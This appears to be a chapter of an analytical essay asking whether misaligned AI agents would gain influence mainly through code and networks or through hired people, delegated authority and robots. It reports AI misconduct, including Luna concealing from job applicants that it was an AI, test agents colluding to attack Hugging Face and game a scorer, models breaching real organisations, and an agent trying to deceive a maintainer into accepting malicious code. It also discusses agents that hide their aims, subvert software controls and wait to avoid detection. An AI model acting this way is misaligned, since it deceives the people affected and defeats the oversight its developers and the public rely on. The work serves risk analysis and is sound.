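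daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, says that Luna didn't tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job. This bears on the mediation premise because people can refuse to work for an agent only if they know they would be working for one. Luna reduced the chance of refusal by withholding information, which no one had told it to do. This doesn't show that Luna had a hidden aim, since it was trying to staff the shop as instructed.

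An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his AI boss "a damn near non-entity". Staff apparently did a lot without instructions. This weakens the shop as evidence that an agent can direct people closely, but it suggests that people will keep a business going around an agent that manages it badly. Andon Labs also set up the experiment to see what would go wrong, so it had more patience with mistakes such as ordering too much stock than most firms would.

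Between Claudius's fridge and Luna's shop, Andon Labs and Anthropic changed the agents' authority at least as much as their skill. Luna could employ people because its owners let it spend money and backed the contracts. Claudius had also tried to hire someone, but an employee stopped it with one message saying it had no authorisation.

### How much authority firms have handed over

AI-run shops are rare, but surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey and the US Census Bureau show that a growing share of ordinary firms use AI. These surveys reveal little about how much authority firms give to AI, because a company that uses agents to draft replies to customers counts the same as one whose agents order parts and assign drivers. Hardly any firm publishes the information needed to judge what a misaligned agent could do inside it: how much the agent can spend without approval, whether it can commit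 staff or equipment, how many of its decisions anyone reads, and how long it would take to replace.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) comes somewhat closer by estimating which tasks firms could delegate. For each occupation, AI models rated how much of each task an agent could do. For managers, 81.8% of tasks reached at least the level where an agent can do a substantial part of the work, the highest share of any major occupational group. But very few reached the top level, because the models left the decision to a human. Clerical work had by far the largest share of tasks at the top level, since its tasks are digital, have clear goals, and end with someone else accepting the result. Concrete placers had no tasks at either level.

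These ratings are AI models' opinions about what agents could do, and a firm may delegate more or less than that. If they are about right, agents will first get authority over orders, schedules and records, with a person approving the larger decisions. Agents would still have considerable influence, because a manager who approves a hundred purchase orders in a morning won't check them very carefully, and the agent that prepared them will have decided most of what the firm buys.

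### Influence that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems could gain most of the influence in society without breaking into anything. According to the paper, institutions serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, whatever its leaders think of them.

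If AI systems do more of the work, that reason weakens. Competition then keeps the process going, because a firm with a human buyer may lose business to a rival whose agent is faster and cheaper, so managers hand over one role after another. The changes can reinforce each other, as people who matter less to the economy find it harder to influence politics and pass laws that would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent, even if no AI system hides its aims or plans a takeover.

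Agents can act through people and firms, which challenges the idea that their influence comes mainly from code and networks. An agent that approves loans works through software, but it has influence only because a bank gave it that role and acts on its approvals. If misaligned, it could pursue an unintended aim through decisions that everyone expects it to make.

People can delegate a role and still control it, however. Shareholders leave nearly all decisions to managers but can replace them. If AI agents do what their owners want, people could use them to watch governments and companies more closely than before. A firm whose agents make expensive mistakes also has a strong reason to take authority back, as the people overseeing Project Vend did as soon as Claudius appointed the wrong chief executive.

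This reply is convincing where little depends on the agent. Anthropic could take back the running of a fridge in an afternoon, but a delivery company that dismissed an agent scheduling every driver might have to stop deliveries, unless it had kept people who knew how to do the job. Obedient agents also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because workers as a group would still lose their bargaining power if each firm's agent faithfully reduced its owner's wage bill. How far the argument succeeds depends on whether firms and governments keep the ability to take roles back, which surveys of AI use don't measure.

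### A company with no people in it

A company normally has owners who can take a role back. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might allow a company with no owners. A person would set up a limited liability company, a common form of small business whose owners are called members. The founding agreement would require the company to do whatever the software decided. The founder would then transfer money to the company and resign as its only member, leaving the software in effective control of a company that can own property and sign contracts.

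The plan depends on what happens to a company when its last member leaves. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves the company after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the founding agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disagrees that existing company law gives software legal personhood in this way. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepts that such companies are possible and worries that they would do best at crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage.

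Even if Bayern is right about the law, a person would have to set up the company and then give up their money. Banks would ask who controls its account, and suppliers would want to know whom to sue. When an agent works for an ordinary company, the people who run the company solve these problems for it, so the agent does better with their cooperation than it would without them.

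## Acting through robots and connected machines

An agent wouldn't need a courier if it had a robot that could carry the parcel. If the robot already took its commands, the agent wouldn't have to pay a fee or explain what is in the box. The mediation premise therefore weakens as people connect more capable machines to AI systems. How far it has weakened depends on whether software can command a machine, whether the machine can do the job, and who has permission to command it.

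### From a line of text to a turning wheel

Suppose an agent has to use a small wheeled robot to take a packet to someone's desk in an office. The surrounding software gives the model a map of the floor and a picture from the robot's camera. The model outputs a tool call naming a navigation tool and a pair of coordinates. A program on the robot plans a path to that point, turns the wheels and steers around the chairs. When the robot stops, the software sends back a new picture, and the model outputs its next call. For the model, this is the same loop as moving a file, except that the results are slower and less predictable.

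Another program controls the wheels because the model is far too slow to do it. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. A language model working without extra reasoning could output only one every two and a half to five seconds, so the robot would fall between commands.

Robot arms need a more elaborate controller than wheels. Some companies use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) as the controller. This is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", into movements of the arm. A language model plans the whole job and chooses the instructions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at the robot maker Figure and at Google DeepMind. Figure's planner was much smaller than the best language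 models, which kept delays short. Sharrock and colleagues infer that a better planner wouldn't yet help much with jobs such as folding clothes, because the controller limits how well the robot does them.

### Delivering the butter

Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, the company that ran the shops with AI managers, wanted to test the planner by itself, so they used a robot too simple to need a VLA. It had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner, but no arms. The models' job was to deliver butter to someone in the building. They had tools to drive, turn, take photographs, read a map, return to the charger and exchange messages with people.

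The test consisted of the whole delivery and five tasks that each isolated one part of it. Six models attempted every task five times. Three people who had not seen the layout also did the tasks, using the same tools through a web page.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model on the task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
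| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Cross the building in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, 40%, compared with 95% for people. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots scored only 27%. Each task was attempted five times, so one lucky run adds 20 points to the task's score. Sharrock and colleagues think luck explains the 60% score for crossing the building. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner.

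Many of the failures involved people. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anybody could have picked up the butter. Other failures happened because the models didn't know what kind of body the robot had. Models steered it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them, which it was doing to warn people about them.

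All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. But the robot carried out the tool calls it received, and the deliveries failed because the models issued the wrong ones. A better model can fix this without any change to the robot.

### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Andon Labs had already written the tools that its models used. An agent that encounters a new machine must first work out how to communicate with it, which was a serious obstacle until recently.

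Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, because there were several ways to do this and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too soon, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

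With only two teams, the exact difference in speed doesn't mean much, but the change since then is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone in 2025, it couldn't connect to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Anthropic had made no particular effort to improve its models' robotics skills.

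Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. After some practice, people can do this fairly well with a hand controller by watching where the ball rolls and correcting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so the robot was capable of the task.

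The experiment suggests that agents are coming to depend much less on engineers who know how to connect a particular machine. They still need someone to give them access. In the second experiment, a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the commands.

### Better controls instead of a better model

Berman and colleagues compared ways of connecting models to robots, mostly in simulation. A model could set the forces in the joints directly, write a program to do so, train a new controller by trial and error, or give instructions to an already trained controller. Success depended at least as much on the connection as on the model.

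Models that controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen by choosing each movement themselves completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then gave the models a pointer they could place on the camera image to identify an object and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading also helped the models steer a robot dog. Most other aids, such as colouring the image by distance, made little difference.

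Giving the models a VLA to supervise helped far more. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. Every model did much better this way than by direct control, but none did as well as the VLA working alone, because they overrode too many good proposals. Supervision was more useful on tasks the VLA could not handle. When Claude Mythos Preview supervised the VLA on three new tasks that it never completed by itself, a substantial share of attempts succeeded.

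Legged robots showed the same pattern. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up, even with the simulator paused while the model worked. The models could steer a robot dog through simple searches and mazes when they sent simple commands to a ready-made walking controller, and the best scored 54 out of 100 over eleven tasks. But none could guide a real robot dog once around an office corridor. They missed turnings, or turned too far and went back the way they had come.

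Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model by itself will underestimate what it can do inside a complete robot system. A firm that installs a better controller could therefore quickly expand what an agent can physically do, without anyone training a new model. This is a problem for a company that assesses a model's dangers once, before release, because it can't know which controllers its customers will connect.

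Real robots also need people nearby to deal with mistakes. In Anthropic's first experiment, the team using Claude sent its robot dog towards the other team's table at a metre per second, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off. In later tests, a robot caught its leg in a small bin and dragged it for a couple of metres, and Grok 4.1 Fast sent a robot towards a glass door because the door reflected the table it was looking for. A person stopped the robot each time. A slow machine in a supervised room is easy to stop, so these tests are a poor guide to what would happen with many machines and few people.

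### How many machines there are to command

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics. That was 9% more than a year before and more than double the total seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of the year's new installations. Outside factories, companies also buy service robots, for example to move goods or clean floors. The federation counted almost 250,000 shipments of professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

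Humanoid robots are much rarer, and counts of them vary. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's figure, which excludes consumer and military models. All About Industries cites the research firm Omdia's count of 13,317 deliveries. Another research firm, Interact Analysis, has the highest figure, which counts robots produced. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that this total rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

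| Type of robot | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 5 million | In use in 2025 |
| Industrial | Over 600,000 | Installed in 2025 |
| Professional service | Almost 250,000 | Shipped in 2025 |
| Humanoid | About 7,000 to over 20,000 | Sold, delivered or produced in 2025 |

Nearly all the robots in the table do a narrow range of tasks. The federation defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", so software can in principle give all five million new movements. But a welding arm in a car factory is fitted with a welding tool and bolted to the floor. An agent that reprogrammed it could weld a different part of the car, or ruin the cars, but couldn't use it to deliver a parcel across town.

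Manufacturers intend humanoid robots for general work, but few do any yet. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000, were in real-world use. That is about one for every 2,500 industrial robots. Most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were running trials with at most a few dozen robots per plant. Sales are rising fast, however. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives a forecast of nearly 60,000 for 2026, and Bank of America expects 90,000.

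Vehicles are further along. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, describes self-driving vehicles as a notable exception to robots' difficulties outside controlled settings and says they have reached "mass-scale deployment". Laboratories are also a promising setting for agents. An arm fixed to a bench can't fall over, so a slow language model can run it without a separate program to keep it balanced. Berman and colleagues consider such an arm in an automated laboratory already plausible. A laboratory also doesn't need a general-purpose robot if its few instruments can carry out the agent's tasks.

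These totals don't measure how many machines would accept an agent's commands. A factory may keep its robots on a closed network, or let an agent schedule their work while only engineers can change their movements. The machine's owner is therefore also an intermediary, but may have to agree only once, like someone who hands over a password. The machine will then carry out suspicious orders as well as ordinary ones, unless the owner has limited what it accepts. Berman and colleagues want better ways to set such limits, so that a system could move certain objects but not others.

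### Forethought's three stages

Today's figures don't show how long physical work will need people. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages through which physical production might come to run without them.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. The workers wear cameras and microphones, and the systems advise each of them as they work and also coordinate large projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It estimates that the best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and that people moving from office jobs to manual work could double the manual workforce's output. Multiplying the three gives twelve, close to tenfold. The estimate is generous, because a firm may lag behind the best for reasons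 that advice can't fix, such as old machinery.

In the second stage, robots take over in factories that run without people and make more robots. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make every part and machine they use. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can multiply faster than large ones, as bacteria do. Forethought uses animals to estimate a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so it suggests that the fastest machines might double in days or weeks.

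Forethought expects physical growth to start later than the growth of AI's abilities because mental work is easier to automate. More data exists on mental work, and the work that matters most for improving AI covers a narrower range of tasks. Forethought also expects physical growth to be slower at first. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI methods doubles every year or less, while robot technology perhaps takes one to four years to double. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but manufacturers would need years to make millions of copies of a perfect robot.

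Once robots can do everything that human workers do, their numbers might double in about a year. One of Forethought's estimates starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half of its factories and equipment. If all of that output went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI systems could then cut that to a year or less. A second estimate asks how soon a robot would earn back its price:

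payback time = price of the robot / value of its work per year

Forethought assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does as much as six workers each earning $40,000 a year, partly because it works day and night. The robot's work is worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building the extra factories would take longer, and after adjusting for this and for cheaper labour, Forethought again arrives at roughly a year. In its appendix, it gives "a few years", which may better reflect how uncertain the calculation is.

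Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If robots followed the same learning curve as the whole economy, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in number. Starting from one doubling a year, the number of robots would grow 512-fold, or nine doublings, in 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years. At the 9% growth that the federation reported for 2025, one doubling takes eight years.

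The calculation depends heavily on robots being able to do every task and keep working. A robot that earns $240,000 a year earns about $4,600 a week. If it breaks down after a week and the repair costs more than that, it never pays for itself, however capable its control system is.

For the mediation premise, the order of the stages matters more than their speed. If Forethought is right, AI systems will direct a great many people before they can do without them. People in the first stage would still be intermediaries, but they would already be used to following an AI's spoken instructions.

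### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how long this dependence on people will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, they discuss what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and increase their numbers after every human had died. Such systems would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips from it, and build and repair the robots that did this work.

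Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within twenty years is less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's view comes largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. Lee expects ten to twenty years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and hundreds of millions of affordable humanoids.

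Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, so software that could control them well would have many bodies to use right away. Lee disagrees about the bodies. Human hands can feel how hard they are gripping, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week.

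They largely agree that a steady production trend would be worth extrapolating once it began. The table shows how long production would take to reach different levels, starting from the 20,000 humanoids made in 2025.

| Robots made per year | If production doubles every year | If it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 million | 12.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 billion | 15.6 years | 9.8 years |

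Growth from 20,000 to the 60,000 forecast for 2026 would triple the number. The figures are consistent with Cotra's ten years if growth stays very fast or a few million robots are enough. Otherwise, they fit Lee's expectations better. But the robots counted can't yet do the work, and Lee would say the trend hasn't started.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that chip production is so valuable that companies will train AI systems on these tasks, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would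 make the factories much faster.

Cotra also suggests that highly intelligent systems might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, much as in Forethought's third stage. Lee accepts that something like this may eventually be possible but thinks it could take decades.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee's strongest argument is about the odd jobs that specialised robots can't do. He expects companies to keep buying robots that do 95 to 99% of a job and having a person do the rest, because that costs less than a humanoid that can do everything. The remaining work includes climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or crawling under a building to connect one. These jobs are spread over the whole world and must be done on site, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for one task in a hundred needs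 that person in Chile.

Cotra guesses that keeping AI systems running currently takes the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If it took 50 million, automating 99% of the work would still leave enough for 500,000. Lee thinks an AI system could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots.

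She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people it needs, because a misaligned system couldn't force or bribe tens of millions of people to serve it but perhaps could with a few hundred. Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how often they break. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that he was wrong.

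Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct and survive it, and a system that needs electricians has a reason to keep some alive. But depending on people for repairs does little to restrain an agent with smaller aims. A technician who repairs a cable restores it for everyone who uses it, usually without knowing which programs depend on it, and can't refuse to help one of them without cutting off the rest.

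## Whether code and networks are the easiest route to influence

An agent that can rely on technicians to keep the cables working still has to choose how to use them. The conclusion of the numbered argument is that code and networks are the agent's easiest route to influence. People often confuse this with two other claims, that digital action comes first and that it matters most.

An AI agent's first action is digital almost by definition, since hiring a courier, approving an invoice and steering a robot all begin with a tool call. Because every route to influence shares this first step, it doesn't show that code and networks are the easiest route. Someone confined to bed with a phone starts everything with a call, but that doesn't make tampering with the phone network their easiest way to get things done, since they could ring a friend and ask.

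In the claim about ease, "code and networks" must therefore be limited to effects achieved mainly by changing data or software, rather than through a person who agrees to help, a role that a firm has handed over, or a machine that moves physical objects.

Ease and importance are separate. An agent can rename every file in a folder within a second, and nobody may ever notice. Running a country's ports would give it enormous influence, but getting that job would probably take years, if anybody allowed it. The speed of digital action is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent could eventually change.

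### Rich in thought, poor in possessions

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave two reasons for expecting misaligned AI systems to act through digital means early on. He was discussing systems far more capable than today's that would already have taken over much of the work of AI research.

His first reason is that such systems could do a great deal of thinking but would own little. He compares two ways of getting more computing power. Better software speeds up every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only chips made from then on. Similarly, a system with no factories or vehicles gains most from work that needs knowledge and hardly any physical equipment, and his leading example is cyber operations.

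An agent's lack of possessions is a reason to start with knowledge-heavy work in general, more than with code in particular. Shulman puts biological design in the same category, and he also expects such systems to bargain with governments. Finding a gap in a tax law or talking a supplier into a discount also takes few possessions. The argument also applies only to poor agents, since one that a firm has given a budget and a warehouse could start with work that requires stock.

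Shulman's other reason is that the controls on an AI system are software. Developers use programs to adjust a model's parameters, study its internal activity and limit what it can do on the internet. If a plan had many physical steps, people would notice many of them and train the system not to take them. Shulman argues that if such a plan got far, the software controls must already have failed. He therefore thinks those controls are the critical thing to watch.

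If he is right, digital action matters a great deal, because weakening the controls would remove an obstacle from every other route. But this doesn't make it easy. Shulman says that cybersecurity is much worse than physical security, but he doesn't offer a measurement. He also calls the position of AI systems that conspire against their developers "astonishingly difficult", since training keeps pushing them to do well wherever people might check. And some controls are run by people other than the developer, such as a bank that limits spending or a customer who reads the bill.

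### Patel's objection about money

Shulman's simplest example of turning digital skill into influence was stealing money, as the North Korean government does, and using it to hire people. Patel objected that the financial system is convoluted, since somebody has to appear in person to open a bank account and there are delays and regulations at every stage. He asked how an AI system would set up all those employment contracts.

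Shulman replied that nobody could build a national army with tens of billions of stolen dollars. He meant only that a system with money could act quietly in some ways, for example by contacting people electronically and paying them, perhaps without their knowing whom they worked for.

That answer is reasonable, but part of the objection still holds. The theft would be digital, but the influence would come from the people hired afterwards, who can still refuse, fail or reveal the plan. North Korea has a state through which to spend what it steals, whereas an agent would have to find its helpers one at a time and get past the identity checks that banks and platforms use.

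Shulman also described a different scenario in which the AI systems wait. If they had already subverted the software controls and nobody knew, people would keep building chip factories, computers and robots for them. Acting early would make sense mainly for a system that expected to be replaced or found out. So even on Shulman's account, the AI systems gain most from what people build and hand over, and their digital skill matters because it keeps people from noticing that they should stop.

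### What happened in 2026

Three disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave the argument its first substantial evidence from real networks. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents to read most of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

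OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and Anthropic had mistakenly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

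The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar while comparing two cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

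All of these actions were digital, but the people who ran the tests had given the agents command lines and a cybersecurity task, not robots, staff or a company budget. Because the agents weren't offered other routes to influence, the tests can't show whether code and networks are the easiest one.

The agents' aims were digital too. They were trying to retrieve data or pass an automatic check, and physical machines would not have helped with either. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating. That aim was "misaligned" in the broad sense of being unintended, but it was very narrow.

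The search for incidents was also selective. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests because OpenAI had found trouble in that kind of test. An unauthorised login is fairly easy to recognise in the records. If a purchasing agent had been favouring one supplier, its orders would have looked ordinary, and nobody was searching for that kind of incident.

For these reasons, we can't use the incidents to rank the routes. We can't use the shops run by AI agents either, since an agent given a budget and told to staff a shop will hire people. A fairer test would give agents a command line, a budget, a list of contractors and a robot, set a goal that any of these could help them reach, and record which they used when the permitted method failed.

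The incidents are better evidence of what happens when agents take the digital route. Two of the obstacles that stopped or slowed the agents were human or financial. AISI's agent needed a maintainer's consent and didn't get it. One of Anthropic's models needed to pay for a service and tried and failed to get money in several ways, much as Patel would have predicted. It then found a free alternative, so the lack of money only slowed it down.

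Anthropic's incidents also suggest that digital action can go unnoticed for longer than a request to a stranger. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. A courier can question an odd delivery, but someone who breaks into a computer through a weak password may not have to deal with anyone who could object.

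The frequency of such behaviour is harder to estimate. AISI's rate was 8% of runs and Anthropic's was about 1 in 23,500, but AISI's runs all used a single difficult challenge, while Anthropic counted a huge range of tests. AISI adds that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

### Four routes compared

An agent could seek influence through code and networks, people it recruits, authority a firm delegates to it, or robots. The table roughly compares these routes under conditions in late 2026.

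| | Code and networks | Recruited people | Delegated authority | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed to start** | A command line and a connection | A way to reach people and a reason for them to help | A role in a firm | Connected machines and good controllers |
| **Speed** | Seconds within granted access, perhaps weeks against good defences | Hours or days per job | As fast as the firm works | Minutes per simple job, years to build many more |
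| **Whose consent** | Nobody's within granted access | Each helper's, usually each time | The owner's once, then routine cooperation from staff | The machine owner's, often only once |
| **Who can undo it** | Whoever runs the systems or holds the hardware | Helpers, platforms and the police | The owner, if the firm can manage without the agent | The owner, or anyone near the off switch |
| **How far it can go** | As far as people and machines act on the data | Most physical jobs, but many helpers attract attention | Anything the firm does | A narrow range of tasks so far |

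Code and networks are the route to influence that an agent needs the least to start on, and the fastest when it acts within its own permissions. Their reach is more limited, because changed data has no influence until it affects what a person or machine does. Delegated authority reaches further but is harder to get. An agent can't simply take a role in a firm, though once it has one, staff and suppliers follow its instructions out of habit.

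The easiest route also depends on the agent's aim. If an agent wants to read a rival firm's plans, it will probably look for them on a computer. If it wants to get a parcel across town, it can book a courier online and has no good reason to break into anything. If it wants its employer to buy from a particular supplier, the simplest way by far is to be the agent that places the orders.

An agent could also combine routes, as in Shulman's example of stealing money to hire people. The phrase "easiest route" is therefore slightly misleading, because a plan is only as easy as its hardest necessary step. The digital step might take a minute, but the plan still fails if the hired driver then calls the police.

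### Switching off the servers

One objection to the conclusion is that whoever holds the hardware can undo what an agent gains through software by restoring a database from a backup, cancelling a login or cutting the power. Shulman accepts much of this. A system that controlled its own servers could ignore instructions, but people could still destroy the servers, and the largest server farms are easy to find. Very large models also need many chips. At the time of the interview, leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model with 80 terabytes of parameters would need at least 500 of the larger ones. Smaller versions of the model would need fewer but would lose some of its abilities.

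People can only do this if they know something is wrong, and Shulman expects a misaligned system to keep quiet early on because its chips are vulnerable. AISI's agents had been acting outside their task for about three days before an alert led anyone to look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the same problem inside AI companies by assessing whether the companies' own agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, and whether they could keep running despite security and monitoring.

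Restoring the data doesn't undo all the harm already done, either. A bank may recover a payment, but a competitor that has learned a secret formula will still know it. The objection is therefore convincing about lasting control but much less convincing about a single harmful act. It also gives little reason to favour the other routes, because an agent that directs a firm's staff runs on the same servers and stops when they do.

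### Agents on the other side

Skill with software gives an attacker less of an advantage if the defenders have it too. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. A defender's agent also has advantages that don't depend on skill. It can read the system's logs and source code with permission, ask colleagues what a strange file is for, and work openly, while an intruder has to avoid attention.

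This objection weakens the step from the skill premise to the conclusion. An intruder has to be better than the target's defenders, and that could become harder even as all AI systems improve. An agent that books a courier faces no comparable defender, only the courier firm's own checks.

The main reply is that the defending agents may be unreliable. Shulman points out that many safety plans depend on one AI system policing another, which fails if all the systems prefer the same outcome. OpenAI's agents are some evidence for this, because hundreds of them cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. But those agents had a shared reason to cheat, and a defender's agent with another task might have behaved quite differently.

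Defenders who have agents may also fail to use them in time. AISI caught its incident afterwards through general security monitoring, and says that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have blocked the behaviour sooner. It concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding. Well-run organisations can probably fix this. Small ones with old software and no security staff will be slower, and an agent that doesn't need a specific target can choose one of those.

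### No need to break in

An agent that a firm already trusts has much less need to hack the firm's systems. Suppose a misaligned purchasing agent aims to send more money to a certain supplier. It could try to alter the payment records, but that would take skill and leave a discrepancy for the accountants to find. It could instead order from the supplier, as it does every week, and give a plausible reason. Placing the order requires no unusual skill, further approval, or additional access.

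Placing an order is a digital action, as defenders of the conclusion could answer, but so is everything else the agent does. This answer only repeats the claim that digital action comes first. The recipient would discard an identical order from an unknown sender, even though it would be just as digital.

A better reply is that every role has limits. The purchasing agent may have a monthly budget, a list of approved suppliers and a manager who reads the larger orders. To get past these limits, it would have to gain more authority, persuade the manager or interfere with the software that enforces them. Shulman's point about controls applies here on a small scale, and an agent with some access to a firm's systems is better placed to try than a stranger.

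But which route is easier depends on how long an agent can wait. Firms tend to give more authority to an agent that does well, so an agent with a long-term aim could get further by placing sensible orders for two years than by tampering with anything. It would have to hide its aim throughout, while its owners kept checking, retraining and replacing it. An agent that expects to be replaced next month can't wait that long, so the quick route through software looks better to it despite the risk.

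The objection therefore applies to embedded AI whose aims fit inside its role, but not to agents that have no role or whose aims reach far outside it. As firms hand over more work, more agents will be embedded in roles that fit their aims.

### How much thinking alone can buy

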